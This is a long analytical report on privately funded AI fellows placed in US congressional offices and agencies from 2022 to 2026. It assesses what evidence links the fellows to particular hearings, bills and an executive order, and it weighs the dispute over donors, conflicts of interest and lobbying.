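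The second row is partly inferred. Horizon's second class applied in 2022. TechCongress was taking applications for January 2024 in the summer of 2023, so its January 2023 class had probably applied by the previous autumn. AAAS's ordinary program had an even longer lead time, with a November 1 deadline in 2023 for fellowships starting the following September. If the deadline was the same in 2022, many of the ordinary fellows who arrived in September 2023 had applied at least four weeks before ChatGPT was released.

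Offices could still change what they asked for after the programs had recruited their fellows. The January 2023 TechCongress fellows interviewed on the Hill just as ChatGPT was becoming a political subject. Moore told Bordelon that he saw it as "a red flag" when applicants wanted to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency, so demand from offices was probably a large part of the reason seven of those ten fellows ended up with AI work.

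### A small share of congressional staff

The 22 AI fellows equaled 0.6 percent of Moore's 2021 figure of about 3,500 legislative staff. Across all subjects, AAAS had 38 fellows, TechCongress 20 and Horizon six, for a total of 64, or less than 2 percent of that figure. The House Energy and Commerce Committee alone had four times as many staff as there were known AI fellows in both chambers.

If Moore was close to right that fewer than twenty legislative staff had a background in technology, and was not counting fellows, the AI fellows of 2023 roughly doubled the number of people in Congress who could explain how an AI system works.

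Most of this help went to the Senate, which had 18 of the 22. Eight of the 100 senators had an AI fellow in their own office at some point in the year. Of the 435 representatives in the House, only Bowman is known to have had one.

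## What the fellows did for AI bills, hearings and agency work

From 2022 to 2025, fellows worked in many of the offices that produced AI bills, hearings and orders, but the public evidence seldom shows what they did. People who say that a fellow shaped a bill may know only that the fellow worked for its sponsor. The evidence is stronger if someone names a task the fellow did. It also matters whether the result became law or policy, and whether it would have happened without the fellow.

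The table shows the results of these tests for ten cases. Two involve students from a Stanford University summer program, who described their work more openly than most fellows from AAAS, TechCongress and Horizon.

| Case | Fellow in place | Known task | Result by early December 2026 | Evidence that it needed the fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate hearing with Sam Altman, May 2023 | Unnamed | "Helping organize" it | Hearing took place, no law | None |
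| Senate AI Insight Forum, September 2023 | Two | None | Policy roadmap, no law | None |
| Senate hearing on AI procurement, 2023 | One (Stanford) | Proposed and prepared it | Hearing took place, no law | Some |
| Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework, 2023 | One | None | Not enacted | None |
| Consumers LEARN AI Act, 2024 | One | Research, drafting, building support | Not enacted | Some |
| Executive order on AI, October 2023 | One (Stanford) | Helped draft it | Signed, later revoked | None |
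| AI work at the federal cybersecurity agency, from 2022 | One | Advised on AI | Fellow became chief AI officer | None |
| CHIPS and Science Act, 2022 | One | Related policy work | Enacted | None |
| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | One | None | Left out of the final defense act | None |
| CREATE AI Act, 2023 | At least one | None | Not enacted | None |

### Two hearings and a closed forum

Altman testified on May 16, 2023, before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology. The chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording of AI mimicking his voice, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023). Altman endorsed independent audits and suggested requiring companies to have a license to release the most capable models. An IBM executive and the scientist Gary Marcus also testified, according to Tech Brew's *Washington has eyes on AI, tech talent, and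 data sharing* (2023).

TechCongress says its fellows helped organize this hearing, but does not say who they were or what they did. Its announcement of the January 2023 class lists nobody with Blumenthal or the subcommittee, and the June 2023 class arrived too late. The fellows may have belonged to the June 2022 class, whose terms were ending, helped from another office, or been former fellows who had joined the permanent staff.

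The claim is plausible because fellows often prepare hearings, but "helping organize" could mean choosing the witnesses or just assembling the briefing books. The hearing would very likely have happened anyway, since Altman ran the company that made ChatGPT, which was already drawing wide attention. Senators were already preparing for his appearance. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Threats and Promises Are Rare Unifying Issue in US Senate* (2023) reported that Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young had agreed before the hearing to help the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, steer the response to AI.

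Those four senators ran the AI Insight Forums that autumn. Photographs from inside the September forum show at least two Horizon fellows, who worked for Heinrich and Rounds, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The forum was closed to reporters and the public, so the two had unusual access, though staff for two of the organizers would normally attend. The photographs don't show whether the fellows suggested guests, wrote questions or just took notes. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap that left committees to write AI bills.

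Liana Keesing, an electrical engineering student, spent the summer of 2023 with the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee through Stanford's program. In *AI, Ethics, and Public Service* (2023), an article from the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI, she recalled that on her first day she proposed a hearing on how the government buys AI. The committee agreed, and she and her colleagues consulted officials, trade groups, academics, companies and ethicists to prepare. She stayed on afterward to help design a bill.

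Keesing's account is one of the few in which a fellow says she started something. The committee already held AI hearings regularly, so she probably influenced the choice of subject more than the decision to examine AI. The committee's chair, Gary Peters, and Senator Thom Tillis introduced a bill on AI procurement in June 2024, but it did not pass before that Congress ended.

### The licensing framework

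In September 2023 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, released a framework that would require companies to get a government license to work on advanced AI. A Horizon fellow in Blumenthal's office had come directly from OpenAI, whose chief executive had supported licensing in May. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not tell *Politico* whether the fellow was helping to develop the plan, and said the senator "makes his own, independent decisions on policy".

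The framework's licensing proposal could have come from sources other than a fellow. Altman had proposed licensing at Blumenthal's own hearing, where other senators discussed a national AI regulator. Even earlier, in April 2023, Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at the RAND Corporation, circulated a detailed licensing proposal by email and claimed to have already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. A fellow with experience at OpenAI could have helped Blumenthal's staff decide which models a license should cover, but nobody has shown that this happened.

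Congress has not enacted the framework or a different bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, which would require developers to submit advanced systems for federal testing. The AI provisions passed in 2023 and 2024 were modest. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2026) listed a pilot program on aerial refueling, a prize competition for watermarking AI content, and research on airport efficiency, and concluded that Congress had taken no action to regulate AI. Wagstaff's list for the next Congress includes restrictions. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 prohibits the use of AI from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and High Flyer. The TAKE IT DOWN Act bans the publication of intimate images without consent, including computer-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them on request.

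### A bill that a fellow helped write

Kiri Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher and one of the six AI specialists AAAS sent to the Senate in 2023, also left the best record of a fellow's work on a bill. In Senator Mark Kelly's office, the team listed ideas for AI legislation. Kelly gave feedback and set priorities, and the staff then developed the ideas he had chosen and looked for Republican partners.

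One of them became the Consumers LEARN AI Act. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to develop a national strategy for teaching consumers about AI. The department would also run a multilingual public campaign and publish guidance on particular uses, such as personal finance and health care recommendations. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Literacy Work*, Wagstaff describes helping to research and draft the bill and build support for it in both chambers and outside Congress.

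Kelly and Rounds introduced the bill on July 30, 2024, and a House version followed on September 19. Neither passed before the Congress ended. In May 2025 the two senators joined with the sponsors of another AI education bill, S. 4596, to introduce a new version that combined the two bills. The combined bill has not become law.

Wagstaff's account meets the first two tests because she worked in the office and names what she did. The process she describes also gave a fellow influence, since whoever helps write the list of ideas affects what the senator can choose. But S. 4596, a similar proposal from other senators, has a lower number than Kelly's bill, so it was introduced first. The House Science Committee also approved a bill on AI literacy in schools in September 2024, and a version of it again in 2026. Congress would have had AI literacy bills without Wagstaff, though probably not Kelly's.

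Wagstaff also analyzed other offices' AI proposals, worked on legislation about NASA, commercial space and aviation, met with companies and constituents, and trained Kelly's staff to use AI. Most of this work would not appear in a list of bills.

### The executive order and agency work

Avi Gupta, a computer science master's student, spent the summer of 2023 at the White House Office of Management and Budget through the Stanford program. His original task was to help write rules on how federal agencies should manage the risks of the AI they use, which involved talking to almost every major agency. When generative AI became a priority for the administration, his small team had the relevant expertise, and he "ended up playing a role in drafting" the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023.

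Gupta, a fellow, clearly states that he worked on the text, but this is his own account and he does not identify any passage he wrote. He attributed his part to being in the right place at the right time. The White House would have issued an order without him, since many offices and agencies contributed to it.

There is less evidence that fellows from the larger programs helped write the order. The Washington Examiner reported that Horizon had placed fellows in the White House, but did not connect any of them to the order. It also reported that Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed a coming executive action. Horizon also had fellows at RAND, but Matheny credited RAND as a whole, and his remark does not show that a fellow worked on those analyses.

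Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In April 2025, his administration replaced the March 2024 memo in which the Office of Management and Budget had finalized the agency rules. Under the order, the National Science Foundation (NSF) had launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource* reported in 2026 that the pilot was still running.

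Lisa Einstein is the clearest case of a Horizon fellow gaining responsibility in an agency. She joined the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian government networks and essential services, in 2022 as part of the program's first class. Before that, she led a research team on disruptive technologies for H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, according to Open Philanthropy. She became the agency's senior adviser on AI in 2023 and its first chief AI officer in August 2024.

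Einstein's promotions are good evidence that the agency valued her work. They also suggest that the fellowship mattered to her career, because it gave her her first job there. It is harder to attribute any policy to the fellowship. The agency published an AI roadmap in November 2023, when she was already its AI adviser, but many agencies were writing AI plans that year. By the time she made decisions as chief AI officer, she was a government official and no longer a fellow.

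Another Horizon fellow, a data scientist, went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. Horizon's profile, quoted by the *Washington Examiner*, describes research on whether export controls could reduce risks from the combination of AI and biotechnology. A third fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did work "supporting export controls". These descriptions do not connect the fellows' work to any rule or bill.

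### The CHIPS and Science Act

The CHIPS and Science Act, which funds chipmaking and research, is the largest enacted law in the table, but dates matter when linking it to the fellows' work. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee told *Politico* that the committee's Horizon fellow had worked largely on policy related to the act.

The fellow, almost certainly Julia Pan, arrived in the summer of 2022. Biden signed the act that August, after years of negotiation. Pan could have helped in the final weeks, but most of her work must have come after the act passed, so it would be misleading to say that a Horizon fellow shaped the law. After an act passes, committee staff monitor how agencies spend the money and whether they meet their deadlines. A fellow can be useful at this stage, when most public attention has moved on.

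Trump criticized the act after returning to office, but in August 2025 his administration used some of the act's money to buy a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

### Senator Banks and chip exports

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act in 2025, which would have given American customers priority over foreign businesses in buying the most advanced chips. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, and some critics of the program saw a connection between the fellowship and the bill because many effective altruists want to restrict chip exports to China. The *Washington Examiner* asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and received no answer.

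The newspaper's timeline links the fellow more clearly to earlier letters than to the bill. While the fellow was in the office, Banks's staff worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia and its relationship with China. The article does not make clear whether the fellow was still there when the office drafted the bill. Letters were also a far more common task than bills among the fellows interviewed for *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*.

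Banks also had his own reasons to support the bill. Republicans who see China as a military threat have wanted tighter chip controls for years, and so have many Democrats, including Warren. Such an office could easily have recruited a fellow who shared this view, and the fellow would have changed its position very little.

The Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its annual defense authorization bill, but negotiators left it out of the final act in December 2025. Banks then got a different measure, the AI OVERWATCH Act, into the Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The measure would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. On December 3, 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the final defense package (Faisal, *US Congress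 Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed, but Congress had not yet voted.

Banks kept working on chip exports after his first bill failed. There is no public evidence that a fellow worked on his second bill.

### What host offices say about supervision

When *Politico* asked congressional offices about their Horizon fellows in 2023, most of them stressed that someone else was in charge.

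| Host office | What its representative told *Politico* |
|---|---|
| Sen. Martin Heinrich | The senator decides policy, and senior aides always supervise the fellow |
| Sen. Richard Blumenthal | The senator makes independent decisions; no comment on the fellow's part in licensing |
| Sen. Todd Young | The biosecurity fellow has limited involvement in AI and focuses on a biotechnology commission |
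| House Science Committee | The fellow works under policy staff to advance the committee's priorities |
| Senate Commerce Committee | The fellow worked largely on matters related to the CHIPS and Science Act |
| Sen. Mike Rounds | No reply |

Horizon gives a similar account, but its statements differ on who sets the agenda. Zwetsloot told *The Chronicle of Philanthropy* that fellows and hosts set it together. Horizon later told the *Washington Examiner* that the host organization entirely drives the work, which leaves less room for a fellow's own ideas.

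These statements are probably accurate about who approves the work. A fellow cannot introduce a bill, sign a member's letter or promise a vote. But even a supervised fellow can influence a decision by choosing which experts to call, summarizing the options or writing the first draft. Open Philanthropy's web page said its fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation" and in educating members and colleagues. Offices also have a reason to play down a fellow's role, since senators don't want to appear to take instructions from a donor-funded aide. TechCongress and Horizon have a reason to play it up when they describe their achievements to funders and applicants.

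Supervisors spoke more openly when David Shorr interviewed them in 2018 for the TechCongress evaluation. One senior aide said the best fellows push their offices somewhat, because they notice opportunities that senior staff and members miss. Another said a fellow was ready to take meetings alone after a couple of months. One office had a firm policy against giving fellows politically charged subjects, while a supervisor in another office thought fellows had better political instincts than people assumed.

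One fellow described the job as finding out what the member was interested in, then looking for where the fellow's own knowledge could help. If most fellows work this way, they mainly affect how well an office pursues its existing goals. They could still change the details of a bill a great deal, because members seldom have firm views on matters such as how to define an AI model.

### Senator Heinrich and the CREATE AI Act

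Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, had more help from fellows than almost any other senator working on AI. TechCongress, Horizon and AAAS all placed people in his office in 2022 or 2023, and the American Political Science Association says it also sent someone there in 2022–23. During the same period, Heinrich became one of Schumer's three main partners on AI and introduced a major AI bill. He had started working on AI years earlier, so his leadership on the issue can't simply be credited to the fellows.

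| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Heinrich and Senator Rob Portman found the Senate AI Caucus and propose a $2.2 billion AI research bill |
| 2020 | Congress includes a modified version of that bill in its annual defense act |
| Summer 2022 | Horizon's Max Katz and a TechCongress fellow join the office |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| Before May 16, 2023 | Heinrich joins Schumer's AI group |
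| July 2023 | Heinrich, Young, Rounds and Cory Booker introduce the CREATE AI Act |
| September 2023 | An AAAS AI fellow joins the office |
| July 2024 | The Senate Commerce Committee approves the CREATE AI Act |
| April 2026 | The same four senators reintroduce it |

The 2019 proposal was the caucus's first bill, according to Defense Daily's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Looks To Invest $2.2 Billion In AI*. It came before Horizon existed and more than three years before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release, other senators asked Heinrich for meetings to learn what the caucus was and what they needed to know, he recalled in his office's *Heinrich named leader in TIME AI 100*. His existing record on AI would have made his office an obvious choice for a fellow who wanted to work on the subject.

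The CREATE AI Act also has a longer history than the fellowships. It would make permanent the National AI Research Resource, the shared pool of computing power and data. A government commission on AI and national security recommended such a resource, and Stanford's AI institute developed the concept, according to *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*, from Sen. Martin Heinrich's office. Heinrich worked to establish a federal task force on the idea, and the task force published a detailed plan in early 2023.

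The sponsors introduced the bill about six months after that plan appeared. The AAAS fellow had not yet arrived and so could not have written the original text. The TechCongress fellow may have helped, but TechCongress has not published that fellow's duties.

Katz is the most plausible contributor among the fellows. He was in the office throughout, supported the AI Caucus, and had helped the Energy Department use its supercomputers. That background suited a bill about giving scientists access to large computers. He could have turned the task force's plan into instructions for the Senate's lawyers, or explained to other offices what kind of computing researchers needed. Neither Heinrich's office nor Horizon has publicly described him doing either.

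Heinrich's interest in research computing could also explain both Katz's placement and the bill, even if Katz never worked on it. Heinrich's office had been working on research computing for years and had good reason to choose a supercomputing specialist.

The bill made progress in both chambers but has not become law. The House Science Committee approved it in September 2024, leaving it ready for floor votes in both chambers (Axios, 2024), but neither passed it before the Congress ended. A new House version appeared in 2025, and the committee approved it 29 to 0 in June 2026. Its provisions might instead pass as part of a larger bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted a framework that would combine the research resource with frontier model safety rules and override many state AI laws (Roll Call, 2026).

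Meanwhile, Biden's executive order gave researchers a pilot version of the resource. If Katz did help write the bill, he worked on a proposal to give an existing program a firmer legal basis.

Heinrich's other bills are some evidence against the idea that Horizon's fellow redirected him toward restricting advanced AI. In 2025 he introduced or reintroduced bills on Medicare payment for medical devices that use AI, preparation for pandemics, and letting financial firms test AI under supervision. The pandemic bill came from a recommendation by the same national security commission. None of these bills would require AI companies to get a license. They seem to continue his earlier interest in research and innovation, with some attention to safety, though a fellow could still have influenced the details.

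### How to tell influence from host demand

The problem in the Heinrich case applies to most of the others. Offices that already care about AI are more likely both to ask for an AI fellow and to write AI bills, so comparing offices with and without fellows would make the fellows look more influential than they were.

A better comparison would be between offices that got a fellow and offices that wanted one but didn't get one. There are enough offices in the second group, since Wagstaff reported that AAAS had 36 congressional fellows for about 90 openings. Researchers could compare how many AI bills, letters and hearing questions each group produced in the year before the fellows started and the year after.

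Even this comparison would be flawed, because fellows choose among offers. An AI specialist with several offers will probably pick the senator who already leads on AI. Researchers would need to compare offices with similar committee posts and records, or find cases in which a fellow's choice depended on something unrelated to AI, such as a visa restriction or a late withdrawal.

Drafts and emails would give more direct evidence. If a fellow's memo proposed a clause that nobody else had suggested, and the clause appeared in the final bill, the fellow almost certainly affected the text. Congressional offices do not have to release such documents, because the Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress. It does cover agencies, so a reporter has a better chance of tracing a fellow's part in an agency document, although agencies can withhold many internal drafts.

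All of these methods would miss some useful work. One TechCongress fellow told Shorr that they had cold-called other congressional offices whose technology proposals seemed misguided, and had sometimes changed their minds. Zwetsloot expected many of Horizon's benefits to be similarly "nebulous and long-term", such as having enough people in government who can answer a policymaker's question about a new technology. A policymaker might drop a bad idea within minutes of getting an accurate answer, leaving no public record.

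## The dispute over private funding of government AI staff

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in *Politico* that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. That December, he reported that five technology companies had helped fund the AI specialists AAAS had just sent to the Senate. Before these reports, mostly ethics lawyers and a few watchdog groups had taken an interest in who funded congressional fellows.

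Other outlets retold the stories in stronger language. In the *Fortune* newsletter *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, in the Asia Business Daily, described fears that the companies wanted to control the debate over regulation for their own benefit.

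### A donor's interests and a fellow's work

Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, objected that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", where they might write the laws for their own field. He called this a conflict of interest. The Washington Examiner repeated his criticism in 2025, citing the principle that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

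Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker, so this charge depends partly on its links to AI companies. It committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Horizon also shared a board member, Helen Toner, with OpenAI and had recruited Senator Richard Blumenthal's fellow from OpenAI. But the $30 million was a grant to what was then a nonprofit laboratory, so Open Philanthropy got no shares that a favorable law could make more valuable. Stretton's remark about industry better fits the companies that helped pay AAAS's fellows, because they had money at stake, although they supplied only about a third of that cohort's funding.

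Open Philanthropy's interest in policy was clearer than any financial interest. It wanted more people in government who took the long-term effects of AI seriously, and it paid for a fellowship partly to get them.

The Senate rule that keeps fellows away from their primary funder's interests is hard to apply to a funder's policy views. Open Philanthropy paid for the whole first class, mostly with one couple's money. If that couple's views on AI policy count as an interest, Max Katz and Julia Pan, the two members of that class in Senate offices, should arguably not have worked on AI. The AAAS fellows satisfy the rule more easily because companies supplied only a minority of their funding, so fellows with some corporate funding may have complied more clearly than those with charitable funding.

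Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, replied that Horizon was a separate organization. In a statement quoted in *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, an article in the conservative magazine The New American, he said Horizon's founders had run the fellowship "as consultants to Open Phil" only until they could set up their own legal entity. Levine also dismissed concerns that Open Philanthropy had a say in screening, training and placing fellows.

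Horizon was legally separate from Open Philanthropy by October 2023, but nearly three-quarters of the money available to Horizon that year came from Open Philanthropy's network. Levine's denial also cannot apply to Katz and the rest of the class of 2022, because Open Philanthropy ran that round itself.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, rejected the idea that hiring from AI companies gives those companies undue influence. He told *The Chronicle of Philanthropy* that some former employees are quite critical of the companies because of what they saw there. He is right that a past job at OpenAI does not show what a fellow thinks. But outsiders still have to trust Horizon's assessment of each person, and ethics rules are partly meant to remove the need for that trust.

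### Whether the program screened applicants for their views

In 2025 Horizon told the *Washington Examiner* that it does not screen prospective fellows for ideological alignment, and that the fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". This may be literally true of Horizon, but it is wrong as a history of the fellowship. In 2021, before Horizon existed, Open Philanthropy openly made alignment with its longtermist priorities a selection criterion for fellows. Zwetsloot ran the project that chose those fellows and then became Horizon's director.

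Readers who saw only the official application page might have missed how much this mattered. Open Philanthropy introduced the fellowship there by saying it believed that AI and biotechnology "can profoundly shape society", which hardly anyone in technology policy would dispute. The announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, was more direct about the kind of community Open Philanthropy hoped to build.

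Open Philanthropy dropped the alignment test from its published criteria for the second round, so Horizon's claim is consistent with the criteria from then on.

A program can also attract like-minded people without screening for them. The effective altruism movement's website listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "global catastrophic risks", and people who browse that category probably already worry about such risks. But Horizon also recruits through university careers pages, such as one at Rutgers, whose readers have no obvious leaning.

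There is some evidence that the fellows disagree with one another. A person close to Horizon told the *Washington Examiner* that the fellows' views on effective altruism and export controls vary widely, but this is weak evidence because the person spoke anonymously and from social acquaintance. The newspaper also found stronger evidence in essays that some fellows had published attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI or opposing heavy regulation. Horizon would be unlikely to select such people if it were enforcing a single view, unless they changed their minds after they were selected.

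### What the public could find out

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had led the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, raised the issue of disclosure in *Politico*. A lobbyist at a meeting speaks for a known client, but a fellow appears to be just another member of a senator's staff, and visitors may never learn that a foundation pays the fellow's salary.

Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation publicly disclosed the first class of fellows. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* lists the fellows with their host offices and places the grant within Open Philanthropy's work on biosecurity and "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". "Covertly" is therefore too strong a word for what Open Philanthropy did, although a constituent or another senator's aide would have had to know to look on a funder's website.

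Congress's disclosure system would have revealed little about Horizon's donors, because even a Senate form that names Horizon as a fellow's funder does not identify them.

Those donors have since become harder to identify. Horizon told the *Washington Examiner* that its many donors "span the ideological spectrum", but most of its 2024 revenue came through donor-advised funds, which can conceal the original donor. Horizon may be right, but outsiders cannot check. Its critics have the stronger argument on disclosure, and Horizon could easily answer them by publishing a list of its large donors.

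### Existential risk and licensing

Two AI researchers told *Politico* that Open Philanthropy's network was drawing Congress's attention to the wrong problems. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which dealt with harms such as discriminatory algorithms. He questioned the emphasis on existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently end human control. Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, criticized the push to license advanced AI.

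The objection about existential risk assumes that Congress can deal with only a few technology questions at a time. If members spend their hearings on a future catastrophe, they may never consider rules against biased hiring software or invasive surveillance. Those rules would restrict products that companies already sell, so the companies would benefit from the delay even if nobody had planned it. The worry is more serious because the funding is concentrated. On LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles* describes Open Philanthropy as the main financial backer of both effective altruism and the field of AI safety.

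Zwetsloot answered that Horizon does not teach fellows policy positions. His examples of their work included auditing AI tools for equity, studying technology infrastructure in Africa and examining biotechnology research in Russia. The equity audits are close to what Venkatasubramanian wanted Washington to work on. But Zwetsloot chose the examples, and they don't show how the other fellows spent their time.

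Congress's record gives little support to the idea that existential risk crowded out other subjects. Congress enacted the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with a present harm, but not Blumenthal's licensing framework. It passed no general law on algorithmic discrimination, but earlier versions of the Algorithmic Accountability Act had failed before Horizon's fellows became a concern.

Raji argued that licensing would protect the companies that already lead the market. A company that needs a license must pay for tests, lawyers and compliance staff before it can sell anything. Google or OpenAI can afford this, but a new competitor may not. "It concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further," she said. Some of the companies likely to benefit had ties to Open Philanthropy.

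Levine countered that such rules would burden the largest firms most. This is plausible if Congress requires licenses only for the most powerful models, because small companies that build ordinary products would not need one. But a challenger building such a model would still face the cost. Strict licensing could therefore cost the leading companies a great deal and also protect them from competition. Which effect is larger depends on which models need a license and how much the process costs, and Blumenthal's framework never got far enough to settle either.

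Companies' behavior gives mixed support to Raji's argument. OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed licensing in May 2023, as the argument would predict. However, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that by 2026 Google, Nvidia and other companies were lobbying Congress to override state AI laws. They evidently did not see all regulation as protection from competitors, but their opposition to state rules does not show how they would have responded to a single federal license.

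Concern about existential risk is also no longer confined to one donor's network. In September 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini 2026) cited a *Politico* poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. A senator who asks about the risk now is responding to voters as well as to experts, though the poll does not show that the risk is real or that it should come before other problems.

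### Borrowed experts and Congress's own capacity

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, who both study Congress, were concerned about Congress's dependence on short-term staff. A fellow spends months learning how an office works, becomes useful and then often leaves. The office can ask for another free fellow the following year, which reduces the pressure on Congress to pay for a permanent expert, whatever the donors' motives.

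Zwetsloot largely agreed. He told *The Chronicle of Philanthropy* that fellowships "are not a long-term solution by themselves" and that government needs permanent expertise of its own. He also thought the programs were too small to meet the demand from either technologists or the offices that want them.

Fellowships did not cause the shortage, since the deepest cuts to House committee staff came two decades before TechCongress existed. But they could still make the shortage easier for Congress to tolerate. Kosar and Graves's objection is hard to test because nobody knows how many experts Congress would have hired if private donors had stopped paying.

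### The case for accepting the help

The programs' defenders first point out that the host office decides which fellows to accept and what they work on. A donor who wanted a particular law would need a fellow to persuade supervisors who have their own politics and could end the arrangement. This control protects against a fellow who openly pushes an outside agenda. It works less well when the supervisor lacks the technical knowledge to notice what a memo has left out, and offices usually want fellows because they lack that knowledge.

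Horizon's arrangement also had many precedents. Scientific societies had been paying for congressional fellows for 50 years, and Google and Facebook had sponsored fellows through the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation. If any outside interest disqualified a sponsor, Congress would lose most of these fellows too. But a society that supports one engineer with no fixed subject is less able to steer policy than a funder that selects people to work on two technologies, so the precedents don't fully resolve the criticism of Horizon.

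The defenders' best argument is that the main alternative to privately funded staff is lobbyists. Travis Moore, the founder of TechCongress, had to rely on a lobbyist for an explanation in 2013, and AI companies now routinely provide such explanations. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* described lobbyists using slides and briefing papers to explain the technology to members and aides. Lawmakers and lobbyists considered this approach successful, citing the lack of progress on bills to regulate AI.

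Lobbyists also greatly outnumber fellows. Public Citizen's *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted close to 700 technology-industry lobbyists working on AI issues in 2023. They made up 20 percent of all AI lobbyists, which implies a total of about 3,500. Congress had 22 known AI fellows that year, or one for roughly every 160 AI lobbyists and one for about every 30 from the technology industry. Many of the lobbyists also worked on other subjects.

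The industry's political spending also far exceeds Horizon's budget. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, by Lazzaro's account, about 16 times what Horizon spent on all its activities in 2023. AI companies and a few of their executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That was six times Horizon's total revenue for 2022 to 2024.

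Companies can also pay to educate aides without placing anyone in Congress. Shaw reported that in 2026 a technology industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies. Congress was preparing to consider AI legislation at the time, and some of the aides worked for co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. An office with its own AI specialist would at least have had someone who could check what the companies told its staff.

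However, the comparison with lobbyists doesn't show that a privately paid fellow is neutral. Unlike a lobbyist, a fellow may see drafts, hear private strategy discussions and attend meetings closed to the public. The case for fellowships is strong as long as Congress won't pay for experts itself, but it would be much weaker if Congress did.

### How the safeguards compare

Donors can have many kinds of interests, so each program's own rules matter a great deal. The table lists the rules or practices that the programs have described publicly. Those listed for TechCongress date from several years after the program began.

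| | TechCongress | AAAS | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate money | Refuses it | Accepted it for the 2023 AI cohort | Refuses it |
| Limit on one donor's share | 25 percent of the budget | None reported | None reported |
| Donors' influence | No say in selection, training or host offices | Companies had no say in selection or host offices | Refuses donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes |
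| Subjects | Technology | All branches of science | Mostly AI and biotechnology |

TechCongress has the strictest rules. An outsider with access to its accounts could check whether a donor had exceeded the 25 percent cap without guessing what the donor wanted. AAAS could not have taken the companies' money under these rules. But new programs usually have few donors, so the cap would have prevented Horizon from launching, and probably TechCongress as well.

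AAAS is partly protected by its size, since no company is likely to redirect a program with well over 200 fellows in dozens of fields. The AI cohort lacked that protection because it had only six fellows and its own donors. AAAS had to rely on keeping those donors out of selection and matching, and it apparently did. Still, fellows know who pays them, and someone who hopes to work at OpenAI or Google later may be careful without being told to.

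Horizon's rules are looser than TechCongress's because they allow one wealthy individual, who may own shares in AI companies, to supply most of the budget. A cap like TechCongress's would now be practical for Horizon, since it has more donors and large reserves. Horizon's conflict-of-interest policy is available on request, according to its first tax return, which Civic Intelligence reproduced.

According to Cause IQ, Horizon also made grants to both of the other programs in 2023, which weakens the differences between the programs' rules. The AAAS grant went to the same AI cohort that Microsoft and OpenAI supported, so although Horizon refuses corporate donations, its donors' money helped pay fellows alongside corporate donations.

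### Criticism from the right

In 2023, critics mostly feared that fellows would serve the biggest AI companies. In 2025, the *Washington Examiner* raised nearly the opposite concern, that Horizon's fellows were advancing effective altruists' goals, especially limits on chip exports that would reduce Nvidia's sales. The newspaper cited Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act but did not show that a fellow had worked on it.

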